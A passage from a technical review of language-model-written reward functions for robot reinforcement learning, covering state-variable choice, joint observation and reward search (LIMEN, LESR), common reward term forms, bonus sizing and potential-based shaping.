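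The rewritten description can still contain information from the success code. If the code counts success when a handle is less than half a metre from its frame, the new description may mention that distance, giving the reward writer a target that Eureka's did not have. This would make comparing the two methods unfair, so Heng and colleagues also evaluated the earlier methods with reconciled descriptions.

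When the user's request and the success code conflict, it isn't obvious which should take priority, because the mistake may be in the code. For example, if the user asked for an open door but the code checks for a closed one, a rewrite that follows the code will make the search optimize for closing the door.

For a task with no success test, GPT-4 writes one in the separate conversation, using another task's description and test as an example. Heng and colleagues describe the results as expert-level but don't measure how often such a test is wrong.

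The reward and the test can share an error. For example, the test for the cube arm might compare the goal height with the cube's centre, the same mistake GPT-4 made in the lifting reward described earlier. An arm that stops two centimetres short would then pass. If the reward contains the same mistake, training will produce an arm that stops short, and the search will count it as a complete success. The state execution table will then show the variables as successful, even though the arm learned the wrong task. Or the test might leave out the two-second hold, so that an arm that tosses the cube past the target height would pass. Nothing inside the loop would expose either mistake, because every number in it depends on the test. A person could catch both by running the test on a few recorded attempts whose outcomes are already known, including some near misses.

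### Results on 20 two-handed tasks

Heng and colleagues compared their method with Eureka on the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks that Ma and colleagues had used, with the same version of GPT-4 and the same five rounds of 16 rewards. They left out nine simpler tasks from the Eureka experiments, mainly because those have few state variables and Eureka already does well on them. Leaving them out is reasonable for a method about choosing variables, but the results don't show how the two methods compare on simpler robots.

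The new method did better than Eureka on nine tasks and about equally well on five, which were all very easy or very hard. It did worse on six: BlockPush, CatchAbreast, CatchOver2Underarm, DoorCloseOutward, ReOrientation and LiftUnderarm.

Nine wins against six losses is a weak result. If each of the 15 decided tasks were a coin toss between equally good methods, a split at least this uneven would occur about 61% of the time. Each score averages five training runs under one finished reward, which reduces the effect of luck in training but not in the search that produced the reward.

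Heng and colleagues added the parts of their method one by one on four tasks to see what each part contributes. The full method had lost to Eureka on two of these tasks (CatchAbreast and DoorCloseOutward) and won on the other two (BlockStack and Pen).

- Reconciled descriptions alone helped only marginally.
- Adding the state execution table raised success on DoorCloseOutward from 37% to 59%. It also made GPT-4 spread its choices more evenly over the variables, which Heng and colleagues measured as the gap between the most-used variable and the average one.
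- Adding the alternation with a fixed threshold of 10% gave 54% on CatchAbreast and 100% on DoorCloseOutward. Eureka had scored 50% and 96%.
- Replacing the fixed threshold with one set for each task gave 35% on BlockStack and 80% on Pen, but brought little progress on CatchAbreast.

The DoorCloseOutward figures are hard to reconcile. Eureka scored 96% in the main comparison, yet the version with only better descriptions scored 37%, although it was supposed to improve slightly on the baseline. In later experiments by Liu and colleagues, which used a different language model, Eureka averaged less than half of its earlier 96%. Results on this task seem to depend heavily on the particular search, the success test or both, so the rise from 37% to 59% is poor evidence that the table helps.

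Heng and colleagues attribute the six losses to thresholds that were too high, which they say kept sending GPT-4 back to choose new variables when it should have been improving the operations. The better results with a 10% threshold on CatchAbreast and DoorCloseOutward fit this explanation. However, the gains over Eureka are only four points each, and the four tasks were picked after the main results were known.

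The explanation is also hard to reconcile with how the threshold was set. The threshold is the average success rate of the first round, and the best reward in a round can't score below that round's average, so round 2 should always rework the operations. Only round 4 could switch to choosing variables, and only if the best of 16 rewards in round 3 did worse than the average reward in round 1. This might happen where changing the variables makes the rewards much worse, but it would affect only one round out of five.

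No independent comparison has filled this gap. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, implements 14 methods but not this one, and none of the 30 design choices it tested separately involves a record of variables. The closest are two ways of giving the model more memory. Showing it a history of four turns clearly helped, while a setting that included the dialogue history had no clear effect. These results give some support to the idea that a longer memory helps, but not to the use of a record of variables in particular.

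Gao and colleagues address the same repetition without tracking variables. Their method, RF-Agent, keeps every reward it has tried in a tree and gives the language model several kinds of instruction. One is to change the reward's structure, such as by adding or removing a term, and another is to change only the weights. A further instruction is to look at rewards from different branches and write one with a different structure. This encourages new variables indirectly, since a new structure will often need them.

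### How well a model identifies relevant variables

A reward function's score depends on both the choice of state variables and the rest of the code. Measuring the choice of variables separately requires a task where the relevant variables are known in advance.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test, though its system learns a reward from human demonstrations rather than writing one as code. A robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state has 19 numbers: 3 for the gripper's position, 9 for its rotation, and 7 for the positions of the person, laptop and table. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. The researchers created the preferences themselves, so they could check GPT-4o's answers.

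| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a model | 0.71 | 0.88 |

With clear instructions, GPT-4o marked every relevant number (100% recall), but about a fifth of its marks were irrelevant (about 80% precision). With instructions such as "Stay away", which don't name an object, nearly half of its marks were wrong. GPT-5 could often infer the missing object by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path to the goal, which removed many of the irrelevant marks but slightly lowered recall.

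Hwang and colleagues also tested how to use the marks. Setting every unmarked number to zero worked well when the marks were correct but badly when they came from GPT-4o. A gentler method worked better. It adds random noise to each unmarked number during training and penalises any resulting change in the learned reward, so the reward can still use the number if the demonstrations strongly support it. This suggests that a search should be slow to exclude a variable based only on the model's judgment.

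However, choosing variables is much easier for the mug task than for a dexterous hand, because a clear instruction more or less names the relevant objects. For a hand, it is often hard to know which extra variables will help the policy learn, and the task description rarely specifies them.

### Testing variables by changing the reward

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) come closest to running the controlled tests that the state execution table lacks. They are concerned with variables that sound relevant but don't help. For example, when two hands must lift a pot, a language model may reward the pot's upward speed. In their experiment, this signal was so erratic that learning collapsed.

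They began with three to eight reward terms per task, taken from rewards that Eureka and a related method, URDP, had written. They gave equivalent quantities a common name, so the pot's position and the scissors' position both became "object position". Then they drew random sets of weights for the terms, trained a policy with each set, and recorded its success.

In an ordinary search, gripper position may seem useful because the language model tends to include it in rewards that are good for other reasons. Random weights rule out that explanation. If success rises with the weight on a term, the term itself is the likely cause, at least in combination with the other terms in that reward.

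A pretrained model for estimating causal effects turned these results into a first graph of which quantities influence each other and the success score. The graph was then corrected using step-by-step recordings from the trained policies. When a language model later writes a reward for a new task, its prompt lists the graph's links and their strengths. The language model must give zero weight to any term with no path to success in the graph.

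Yang and colleagues built the graph from 14 of the 20 two-handed tasks and tested it on the other six. The rewards reached an average success rate of 85% without revision. When the language model instead guessed the graph from the task description and available observations, the average fell to 9%. Its guesses removed useful terms and kept useless ones. The instruction to zero out everything else probably made those errors worse, as with the zeroed numbers in the mug task, so ordinary implicit selection isn't necessarily this poor.

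The graph also has to be accurate. Leaving out any one of three parts of the estimation procedure reduced the average to between 35% and 38%.

A further test used recordings of a real robot under human control, with 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks. A good reward should give a successful attempt a higher score than a failed one. Rewards written with the graph did this for 96.5% of success-failure pairs on average, compared with 53.9% for rewards written without it. Guessing would give 50%.

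Building the graph requires many training runs, so the method is worthwhile only if a designer has many similar tasks. It also generates 16 rewards for each new task, and someone still has to train policies to find out which work. The six test tasks use the same pair of hands as the other 14, which helps the graph transfer. However, a graph built from all 20 tasks also gave success rates of 64% to 89% on three tasks with single robot arms.

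It is less clear how often irrelevant variables cause a reward to fail. Yang and colleagues found that 21.2% of Eureka's rewards on the 20 tasks produced no useful learning, and another 10.4% let the agent earn high reward without succeeding at the task. They attribute these failures to a lack of causal structure. But a reward with well-chosen variables can fail in the same ways if a formula or weight is wrong, as with the penalty that shrinks as the object spins faster.

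### Removing redundant variables

Knowing the causal links could also help with duplicates such as cube position and cube height. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) treats this as finding the lowest-cost set of variables that covers everything the reward must account for. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, gives each variable a cost, and marks the ones that must be covered. A variable counts as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered.

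In the cube task, cube position determines cube height, so a reward that includes position doesn't need height as a separate input. On larger graphs, a standard minimum-cut algorithm finds the cover with the lowest total weight. It treats each variable's weight as a flow capacity and finds the set of variables with the smallest total capacity whose removal blocks all flow from the root causes to the marked variables. The algorithm doesn't have to try every subset, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the graph.

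The method assumes that someone knows the causal links, but a language model guessed these badly in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Covering a variable also doesn't guarantee that the final reward can express it. Cube height determines the hold counter, so cube position covers the counter too. But Shi and Knox build the reward as a weighted sum of the selected variables, and no weighted sum of positions equals the number of consecutive steps the cube has stayed above a line. A designer who followed the rule strictly could therefore delete the only variable that measures the two-second hold.

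## Choosing what the agent observes together with its reward

The state variables in a reward function are used only during training. The policy selects actions based on its observation, which a person has usually fixed in advance. A language model that chooses variables only for the reward may therefore choose one that the policy never observes.

### When the reward depends on something the policy lacks

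In the invented code for the cube task, the observation contains the joint angles, the gripper's position and the cube's position. It leaves out the goal height, which is fine if that height never changes. Suppose instead that the simulator draws a new goal height uniformly between 10 and 30 cm for each episode, and the reward is 1 if the arm holds the cube within 2 cm of it. The policy can't tell one goal from another, so the best it can do is stop at the same height every time. Stopping at 20 cm, for example, works for goals between 18 and 22 cm, or 20% of episodes. With the goal height in its observation, the policy could succeed every time.

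For a single decision like this one, the cost of hiding a variable is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a R(s,a)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\big]$$

where $a$ is the height at which the arm stops, $s$ is the full state, and both averages run over the possible goal heights. The first part is what a policy could earn if it knew the goal, which is 1. The second is the most it can earn without knowing, which is 0.2. The cost is zero when one action is best for every hidden value. That is why hiding the hold counter does little harm: the arm should keep holding the cube whether it has done so for half a second or for one and a half.

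Rewriting the reward can't raise the success rate above roughly 20%. A badly weighted term could produce a similar result, so the language model might spend every remaining round of the reward search adjusting weights.

Hiding a variable from the reward can be worse than hiding it from the policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a robot that feeds a person with a spoon. A policy that could not observe the food still learned to feed properly when trained on the true reward, presumably because holding the spoon steady works wherever the food sits on it. But when the reward was learned from preferences without observing the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth and spilled the food.

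### Features written by a language model

Sometimes the policy has the information but not in a convenient form. A network that receives the positions of the gripper and the cube can in principle learn to work out the distance between them, but people who build benchmarks often compute such quantities in advance. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, removed hand-made design choices one at a time from robot tasks in a widely used suite. On the humanoid, the score fell from 7,554 to 0 without the designed observation, but only to 5,237 with a sparse reward. On a robot hand, it fell from 38,777 to 2,114 without the designed observation and to 0 with a sparse reward. Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on tasks from the same suite, so its rewards benefited from observations that people had already tuned.

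Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, had GPT-4 write the convenient form. Their method, LESR, gives GPT-4 a description of the task and of each number in the state. GPT-4 writes a function $F$ that computes extra features, such as a distance or a relative angle, and the policy receives these alongside the original state. GPT-4 then writes a second function $G$, an additional reward that must use the new features. The agent trains on

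$$r + w\,G(s, F(s))$$

where $r$ is the environment's own reward and $w$ is a small weight.

After a short training run for each candidate, GPT-4 is told how well the policy did and how smoothly the reward varies with each input. The measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest value of $|r_1 - r_2| / |x_1 - x_2|$ over pairs of recorded steps, where $x$ is the input and $r$ is the reward. The constant is high when tiny changes in an input come with large jumps in reward, and Wang and colleagues argue from a theorem that such a relationship is harder for a network to learn. One weakness of the measure is that multiplying an input by ten cuts its constant to a tenth without adding any information.

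The experiments separate the two functions. These are success rates on four of the simulated robot tasks, averaged over five training runs:

| Task | Original setup | Features only | Added reward only | Both | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes an object | 7% | 78% | 6% | 91% | 7% |
| Four-legged body crosses an open maze | 0% | 0% | 15% | 17% | 13% |
| Hand opens a door | 53% | 46% | 63% | 88% | 83% |
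| Hand uses a hammer | 28% | 22% | 29% | 53% | 32% |

On the pushing task, nearly all the improvement came from giving the features to the policy. Using them only in the reward did not help, even though the policy had the full original state in both cases. In the maze, the features did not help without the added reward. The hammer results varied so much between runs (the standard deviation for the combined method was 38 points) that the differences may be due to chance.

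Using the features and the reward function together was not always better than using one alone. On a walking task for the four-legged body, measured by the environment's own reward, the features alone scored 5,359 and the two together scored 4,343. The functions also worked with other learning algorithms. With PPO, which most of the robot results in this field use, the saved functions raised success on the pushing task from 6% to 81%.

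*LERO* (Wei, Shan and Li, 2025) extended the idea to teams of agents that must spread out over a set of landmarks. A language model writes reward and observation functions, and an evolutionary search trains agents with pairs of these functions and revises the best pairs. On one task, the share of landmarks covered rose from 0.24 to 0.747 with one learning algorithm. Tests without the evolutionary search showed that whether new rewards or new observations helped more depended on the algorithm as well as the task. In one setting, new observations improved coverage by 27.9%, while new rewards did not improve it. With another algorithm on the same task, new rewards helped more than new observations.

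### How LIMEN searches over pairs of programs

LESR starts from the state vector that a benchmark already supplies. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, start from the raw contents of the simulator and search for the whole observation along with the reward. They call the pair an interface and their system LIMEN. In the notation used earlier for reward design, the search has a second unknown:

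$$(\phi^*, R^*) \in \arg\max_{\phi,\,R} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(\phi, R))\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the observation map, a function that turns the simulator's state into the list of numbers the policy receives, and $F$ is again the task score. For the cube task with a changing goal height, a candidate might look like this invented pair:

```python
def get_observation(state):
    to_cube = state.cube_pos - state.gripper_pos
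    to_goal = state.goal_z - state.cube_pos[2]
    return jnp.concatenate([state.joint_pos, to_cube, jnp.array([to_goal])])

def compute_reward(state, action, next_state):
    before = jnp.abs(state.goal_z - state.cube_pos[2])
    after = jnp.abs(next_state.goal_z - next_state.cube_pos[2])
    return before - after
```

The same model writes the observation and reward functions in one reply, so it can let the policy observe whatever the reward depends on, but nothing requires it to. The checks before training test syntax, execution and array shapes, but not whether the two functions use the same variables.

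A search runs for 30 iterations and tries one new candidate pair in each. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gets the task description, one earlier pair to improve on (the parent), the best pairs so far, and recent failures with their error messages. It also gets advice that depends on the parent's success rate. The advice is to redesign the observation or the reward if the rate is 0%, and to simplify if it is above 90%.

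The search picks parents from an archive laid out as a grid. One axis is the number of values in the observation, in bins of about 50 up to a maximum of 512. The other is the complexity of the reward code, measured in syntax tree nodes. Each cell keeps its highest-scoring pair of observation and reward, so a compact observation with a simple reward survives even if a larger, more complex pair scores higher. The search usually draws the parent from the whole archive, favouring high scores, and otherwise from one of several subpopulations that evolve separately.

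An observation's size is a poor guide to its content, though, since two observations of 90 numbers built from entirely different variables fall into the same column. Typically 15 to 20 cells are occupied after 30 candidates, which is at most about two candidates per occupied cell, so candidates within a cell compete little.

For each candidate, LIMEN trains policies on three seeds and uses their average success rate as the candidate's fitness. On grid puzzles, a short training run first removes candidates that rarely succeed. A search took between 26 minutes and five and a half hours on a single graphics processor and cost $2 to $6 in model calls.

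### Results on five tasks

Three of the tasks are grid puzzles and two are simulated robots:

- Easy: pick up a blue pyramid on a nine-by-nine grid that also contains other objects.
- Medium: pick up a yellow pyramid and put it down next to a green square.
- Hard: in a 13-by-13 grid with four rooms, pick up a blue pyramid, which turns into a green ball, and put the ball next to a yellow hexagon.
- Go1: keep a four-legged robot standing, on average within 10 cm of its starting point, while sideways pushes hit it at regular intervals.
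- Panda: make a robot arm follow a moving target with an average error below 2 cm.

Jaswal and colleagues ran the joint search and two restricted searches, one that changed only the observation and one that changed only the reward. They then retrained from scratch on ten seeds with the best result of each search. The sparse variant uses the default observation and rewards only success.

| Task | Joint | Observation only | Reward only | Sparse |
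|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | *97%* | *90%* | *55%* |
| Medium | 99% | 99% | 19% | 9% |
| Hard | 85% | *33%* | 1% | *7%* |
| Go1 | 48% | *7%* | *44%* | *7%* |
| Panda | 45% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The italicized values are matched to variants by inference from the paper's remarks that the sparse variant failed on everything except Easy and that robot tasks tend to be limited by their rewards. The text also gives 100% for observation-only search on Easy, which doesn't match any of the retraining results.

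The default observation in the puzzles is a seven-by-seven view from the agent's position. A reward for approaching the pyramid helps little when the pyramid is outside that view, which is the goal-height problem again. The policy has a memory and receives its previous reward as an input, so it could in principle search by tracking whether the reward rises or falls, but it evidently didn't learn to. Jaswal and colleagues conclude that the default observation lacks structured information about how objects relate to each other. But the evolved observations also scan the entire grid for the objects, so part of the improvement comes from information outside the default view.

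The joint search's large lead on Hard is uncertain because its results varied widely across seeds. When Jaswal and colleagues repeated the joint search on the puzzles with five different seeds, it succeeded every time on Easy and Medium. On Hard, two searches reached 76% and 69%, while three stayed below 10%. The 85% in the table comes from retraining the winner of the 76% search. They report no such repeats for the restricted searches, so comparing 85% with 33% means comparing the best of five joint searches with what appears to be a single observation-only search.

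Panda is the clear case against designing the observation and reward together. The joint search got 45%, while searching for the reward alone got 70% with a simple reward of four terms. The evolved observation contains 94 numbers, including the same tracking error at three scales and predicted errors at six future moments. Jaswal and colleagues blame the observation's complexity for the worse result and suggest a penalty on its size.

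There is some evidence against that explanation. *Observation Space Matters* (2020) added inputs such as a frame counter and random numbers to the observations in simulated walking tasks, and none noticeably changed the learning curves. Dozens of overlapping features could still affect learning, particularly for Panda's policy network, which has only 32 units in each layer.

Luck in the search may account for some of the gap, because the best of 30 noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. During the search, the joint interface scored 67% on three seeds, close to the 71% for the reward-only version. On ten new seeds with the same amount of training, its score dropped to 45%, while the reward-only score barely changed.

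The joint search could have found the better solution by keeping the default observation and writing the same four-term reward, but it had to explore many more combinations with the same 30 candidates. Park and colleagues similarly describe shaping several parts of an environment at once as a tricky, non-convex optimisation problem. Joint design also makes results harder to interpret. On Go1, success rose from 32% to 55% when a new candidate rewarded position whether or not the robot was upright, but the same candidate also changed how the observation encodes position.

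### First guesses and surplus inputs

To find out how much the search contributed, Jaswal and colleagues also asked the language model for 30 independent interfaces per task, using the same task prompt but no feedback. They trained an agent with each one under the same conditions as LIMEN's candidates.

| Task | Average of 30 samples | Best from LIMEN during search |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 2.1% | 97% |
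| Hard | 0.8% | 76% |
| Go1 | 21.5% | 55% |
| Panda | 10.9% | 67% |

Comparing an average with a maximum exaggerates the difference, but even the best of the 30 samples fell well short of LIMEN's best on every task. Whether revision beats sampling for reward design in general is covered later, with the controlled comparisons.

On Medium, observation-only search reached 99% with only a reward for success, so a good observation was enough. The typical first guess therefore either had a poor observation or came with a reward that made learning harder than no shaping at all. The success rates alone can't show which, because they measure whole interfaces. They are only indirect evidence of how well the model chose its variables.

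The main tendency seems to have been to include extra information rather than leave things out. The best observation for Easy has 174 numbers, more than for any other task, although Easy only requires walking to a pyramid and picking it up. Three maps of the surrounding seven-by-seven area make up 147 of those numbers. The offset to the pyramid, the agent's direction and the contents of the square ahead would cover most of what the agent needs.

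The set-up encourages observations larger than the task needs. The model is prompted to include all the information required for the task, the fitness measure doesn't penalise size, and the archive reserves cells for large observations. The surplus did no visible harm on Easy, where the policy reached 99%, but someone must reproduce every extra number outside the simulator.

*Designing Observation and Action Models for Efficient Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LOAM, which has a language model design the observation and the action space, meaning the set of commands the policy can give, such as motor torques or target joint angles. *DeLF* (Afshar and Li, 2024) had earlier proposed using language models for the same two components. Here too, the model's first guesses vary, so LOAM generates several designs and gives more training to the ones that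 look most promising as results come in. On two suites of simulated robot tasks, HumanoidBench and Isaac Lab, policies trained with LOAM's designs learned faster and ended up better than those trained with handcrafted designs.

Racing uses less computation than training every candidate in full, but it could drop a slow-starting design that would have finished ahead of the others. LOAM improves the observation and actions without designing the reward alongside them, so it also leaves LIMEN's question unanswered.

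### Inputs that exist only in the simulator

A reward function is needed only during training, so it can use any variable in the simulator. The policy needs its observation whenever it runs, including after training, so the variables in the observation must still be available then. LIMEN passes the same complete state to both functions, and its evolved observations make full use of this access.

The Go1 observation includes the force of the current push, which a walking robot doesn't ordinarily have a sensor for, and the robot's exact distance from its starting point, which it would have to estimate. The Panda observation even includes where the target will be up to 1.6 seconds later, computed from the equation of the target's path, which is information no camera could provide for a freely moving object.

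This dependence may already show up in the simulator. Jaswal and colleagues retrained with the Panda interface on altered versions of the task. Success fell only from 46% to 43% when the target moved faster, but it fell to 26% when the target's path was larger. The simulator gives the interface the frequencies of the path but not its radius, so code that predicts the target must hard-code the original radius. Its predictions would be wrong on the larger path, which could explain the drop, although the larger path may simply be harder to follow.

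Designers of real robots tend to be more selective about what the agent observes. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), which trained a four-legged robot in simulation, left out a sensor reading because it drifted quickly. The paper reported that a compact observation helped the policy work on the physical robot.

LESR doesn't require the simulator's full internals, but it computes its features from state vectors that are exact simulator readings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't add information those vectors lack. LERO comes closest to what a deployed agent would need, because its observation functions use only what each agent has observed so far, while its rewards can use the full state. LIMEN could do the same by giving the language model one list of variables for the reward and a shorter one for the observation.

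A designer can also use the full state during training and remove it afterwards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) describes two standard approaches. In policy distillation, a policy trains with full information, and a second policy that receives only the realistic observation is then derived from it. In privileged value learning, only the value function, which estimates future reward during training, uses the hidden state. Neither approach helps if the right action depends on something the robot can't measure or infer. LIMEN's puzzle policies also take the previous reward as an input, so anyone who deployed them would have to keep computing the reward and every variable in it.

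## How reward terms are built, combined and weighted

After choosing state variables, the language model must turn them into reward terms and decide how much each term counts. Some systems have it write all of this as code. In the simplest case, people write the terms and the model only fills in the settings.

### Setting the parameters of ready-made terms

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used a reward of the form

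$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is a residual, which measures how far the robot is from a target $\psi_i$. If a four-legged robot should raise its body to 0.4 metres, the residual is its current height minus 0.4. The function $n_i$ turns the residual into a penalty that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and $w_i$ is the weight. The reward is therefore never positive, and is zero only when the robot meets every target.

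GPT-4 works in two steps. It first completes a form that describes the motion in words, with blanks for quantities such as the height and tilt of the body. It then converts the description into function calls. For lifting an apple to half a metre, the calls might be:

```python
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "apple")
set_obj_z_position_reward("apple", 0.5)
```

Yu and colleagues picked default weights that give the terms roughly equal magnitudes, such as 1.0 for body height and 0.1 for forward speed. GPT-4 can switch a term off by setting its weight to zero, but it mainly sets the targets. A planner then searches at every control step for actions that maximise the reward, so a person can watch the robot and correct it in real time.

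The method reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% when GPT-4 combined ready-made movements. Without the form, GPT-4 often rewarded opening a drawer but not moving the hand to the handle, so nothing in the reward guided the planner to make that movement.

The fixed terms make the output more stable, but GPT-4 can only reward things that someone has written a term for. Yu and colleagues also note that their design doesn't support rewards that change over time.

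### Common forms in free-form code

When the model writes the whole function, most of the reward terms it needs take one of a few forms. In the table, $d$ is the distance from gripper to cube in metres, $a$ is the vector of motor commands, and $h$ is how far the cube has risen. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

| Form | Formula | Use in the cube task |
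|---|---|---|
| Distance | $-d$ | Bring the gripper to the cube |
| Exponential | $e^{-d/T}$ | The same, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Penalty | $-\lVert a \rVert^2$ | Avoid large motor commands |
| Milestone bonus | $\mathbf{1}[h \ge h_{\text{goal}}]$ | Reach the goal height |
| Gating | $\mathbf{1}[\text{grasped}] \cdot h/h_{\text{goal}}$ | Count height only while the arm holds the cube |

A plain distance term gives the same credit for each centimetre of approach, near or far. But it is negative on every step, so an agent that can end the episode early may gain by doing so. For example, an arm that can't yet reach the cube may get its highest total reward by knocking the cube off the table, if that ends the episode.

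The exponential $e^{-d/T}$ converts a distance $d$, here in metres, into a reward between 0 and 1. The temperature $T$ sets how quickly the reward fades with distance. With $T = 0.1$, the reward is 0.90 at one centimetre and 0.007 at half a metre. With $T = 1$, it is 0.99 and 0.61. The lower temperature makes the reward about nine times more sensitive to small movements at one centimetre, but about nine times less sensitive at half a metre, where an untrained arm is likely to be. A designer can add a term with each temperature so that the reward is sensitive at both distances. The prompt that Liu and colleagues use for MLREF requires a separate, named temperature for every term transformed this way, so the model can adjust one without changing the others.

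Penalties usually need small weights, because an arm penalised heavily for moving can get the most reward by staying still. Another option is to penalise only the excess over a limit, as in $-\max(0, v - v_{\max})$ for a speed $v$. When Yu and colleagues moved their system to a real arm, they added a hand-written term that penalises the gripper's speed only above a threshold.

The milestone bonus in the table applies on every step that the cube spends at the goal height. To apply it only once, the code must end the episode or record that the bonus has already been applied.

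Gating prevents the agent from collecting a reward in the wrong way. Without the grasp condition, an arm could earn the height reward by batting the cube into the air. But a gated term gives no signal until its condition holds, so another term has to lead the agent to meet it. A gate also commits the agent to one strategy, as when GPT-4 rewarded turning a tap only while the arm gripped it. For a two-handed task, a gate might require contact from both hands, as in the example below from the system RDA.

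Most model-written rewards combine their terms in a weighted sum, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_k w_k \, m_k(s,a)$$

where $m_k$ is a term and $w_k$ its weight. One reward for the cube arm might be

$$R = e^{-d/0.1} + 5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{grasped}] \cdot \frac{h}{h_{\text{goal}}} - 0.01\,\lVert a \rVert^2 + 50 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{held for two seconds}]$$

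The effect of a weight depends on the scale of its term. If the code used $h$ in centimetres instead of dividing it by the goal height, a weight of 5 would make a 20-centimetre lift worth 100 per step instead of 5. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, so only the ratios between weights affect which behaviour is best. Because the terms are added, the agent can make up for a low value on one with a high value on another, and wrong weights can make that trade attractive. The section on misspecification covers this problem.

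### Why touching can pay more than lifting

If an arm can get more reward by resting its gripper on the cube than by finishing the task, as in the earlier example, the bonus for finishing is too small. Suppose an episode lasts up to 200 steps. The arm gets a reward of 1 for each step it touches the cube and 50 for lifting it, which ends the episode. An arm that touches the cube from step 20 and lifts it at step 60 gets 90 in total, 40 for touching and 50 for lifting. An arm that touches the cube from step 20 until the last step without lifting it gets 180.

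For lifting at step 60 to pay better than touching until the end, the bonus $B$ must satisfy

$$40 + B > 180, \quad \text{so} \quad B > 140.$$

The 140 is the touching reward the arm loses by ending the episode 140 steps early. An arm that lifts sooner loses more, so the required bonus rises as the arm improves. Lifting at step 30 would require a bonus of more than 170.

Even with a bonus of 150, the best policy is to delay the lift, provided that the arm can tell when the episode is about to end. Lifting at step 60 now earns 190, which is more than 180, but touching the cube until the last step and only then lifting it earns 179 + 150 = 329.

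Discounting by a factor $\gamma$ changes the calculation, because waiting one more step earns 1 now but reduces the value of the bonus from $B$ to $\gamma B$. Waiting gives a higher return when $1 + \gamma B > B$, or equivalently when $B < 1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that limit is 100, so any larger bonus makes it best to lift immediately. The right bonus therefore depends on the discount factor, a training setting that doesn't appear in the reward code.

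### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a way to add intermediate rewards without creating this problem. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. On each step from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ must be the same discount factor that training uses. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

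$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) &= \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots \\
&\quad + \big[\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})\big] \\
&= \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)
\end{aligned}$$

The sum telescopes: each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the final potential is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on where the episode started and not on what the agent did. Every policy's return from that starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change.

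The theorem holds for any potential, including a bad one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the converse, that an added reward preserves the optimal policies for every environment and original reward only if it takes this form, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the related result that a change to the reward shifts all returns from each starting state by a constant only if the change is potential-based.

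*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains intuitively that each transition subtracts the potential the previous one added, but no transition follows the last one to subtract what it added. The designer must therefore set the potential of every terminal state to zero. A similar condition applies when an episode stops at a time limit.

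In the touching example, let $\Phi$ be 1 while the arm touches the cube and 0 otherwise, and set $\gamma = 1$ to keep the numbers simple. The bonus for lifting is still 50.

- An arm that touches the cube at step 20 and lifts it at step 60 gets +1 on first contact, 0 for each further step of contact, and −1 when the episode ends. With the bonus, it earns 50.
- An arm that touches the cube until time runs out gets the same +1 and −1, and earns 0.

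Any positive bonus now makes lifting better. Stalling earns nothing, and when $\gamma$ is below 1, it reduces the value of the bonus by delaying it. The arm also can't gain by repeatedly touching and releasing the cube. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each touch adds 0.99, and a release on the next step subtracts 1, which is discounted to 0.99, so the two cancel.

Suppose the potential for touching is 60 and the code omits the line that resets it when time runs out. The arm that lifts still earns 50, but the arm that only touches keeps its 60, so the guarantee fails.

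*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, if the only ordinary reward is for reaching the goal, resetting the potential gives every episode that misses the goal the same return, however close it came. The paper leaves terminal potentials in place, which gives up the guarantee but speeds up learning more.

Potential-based shaping can still speed up learning when the totals are equal, because the agent receives reward right after a useful action instead of at the end. In the Q-learning algorithm, adding $F$ is equivalent to using $\Phi$ as the initial estimate of each state's value. This helps the agent learn faster if the potential is good, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one.

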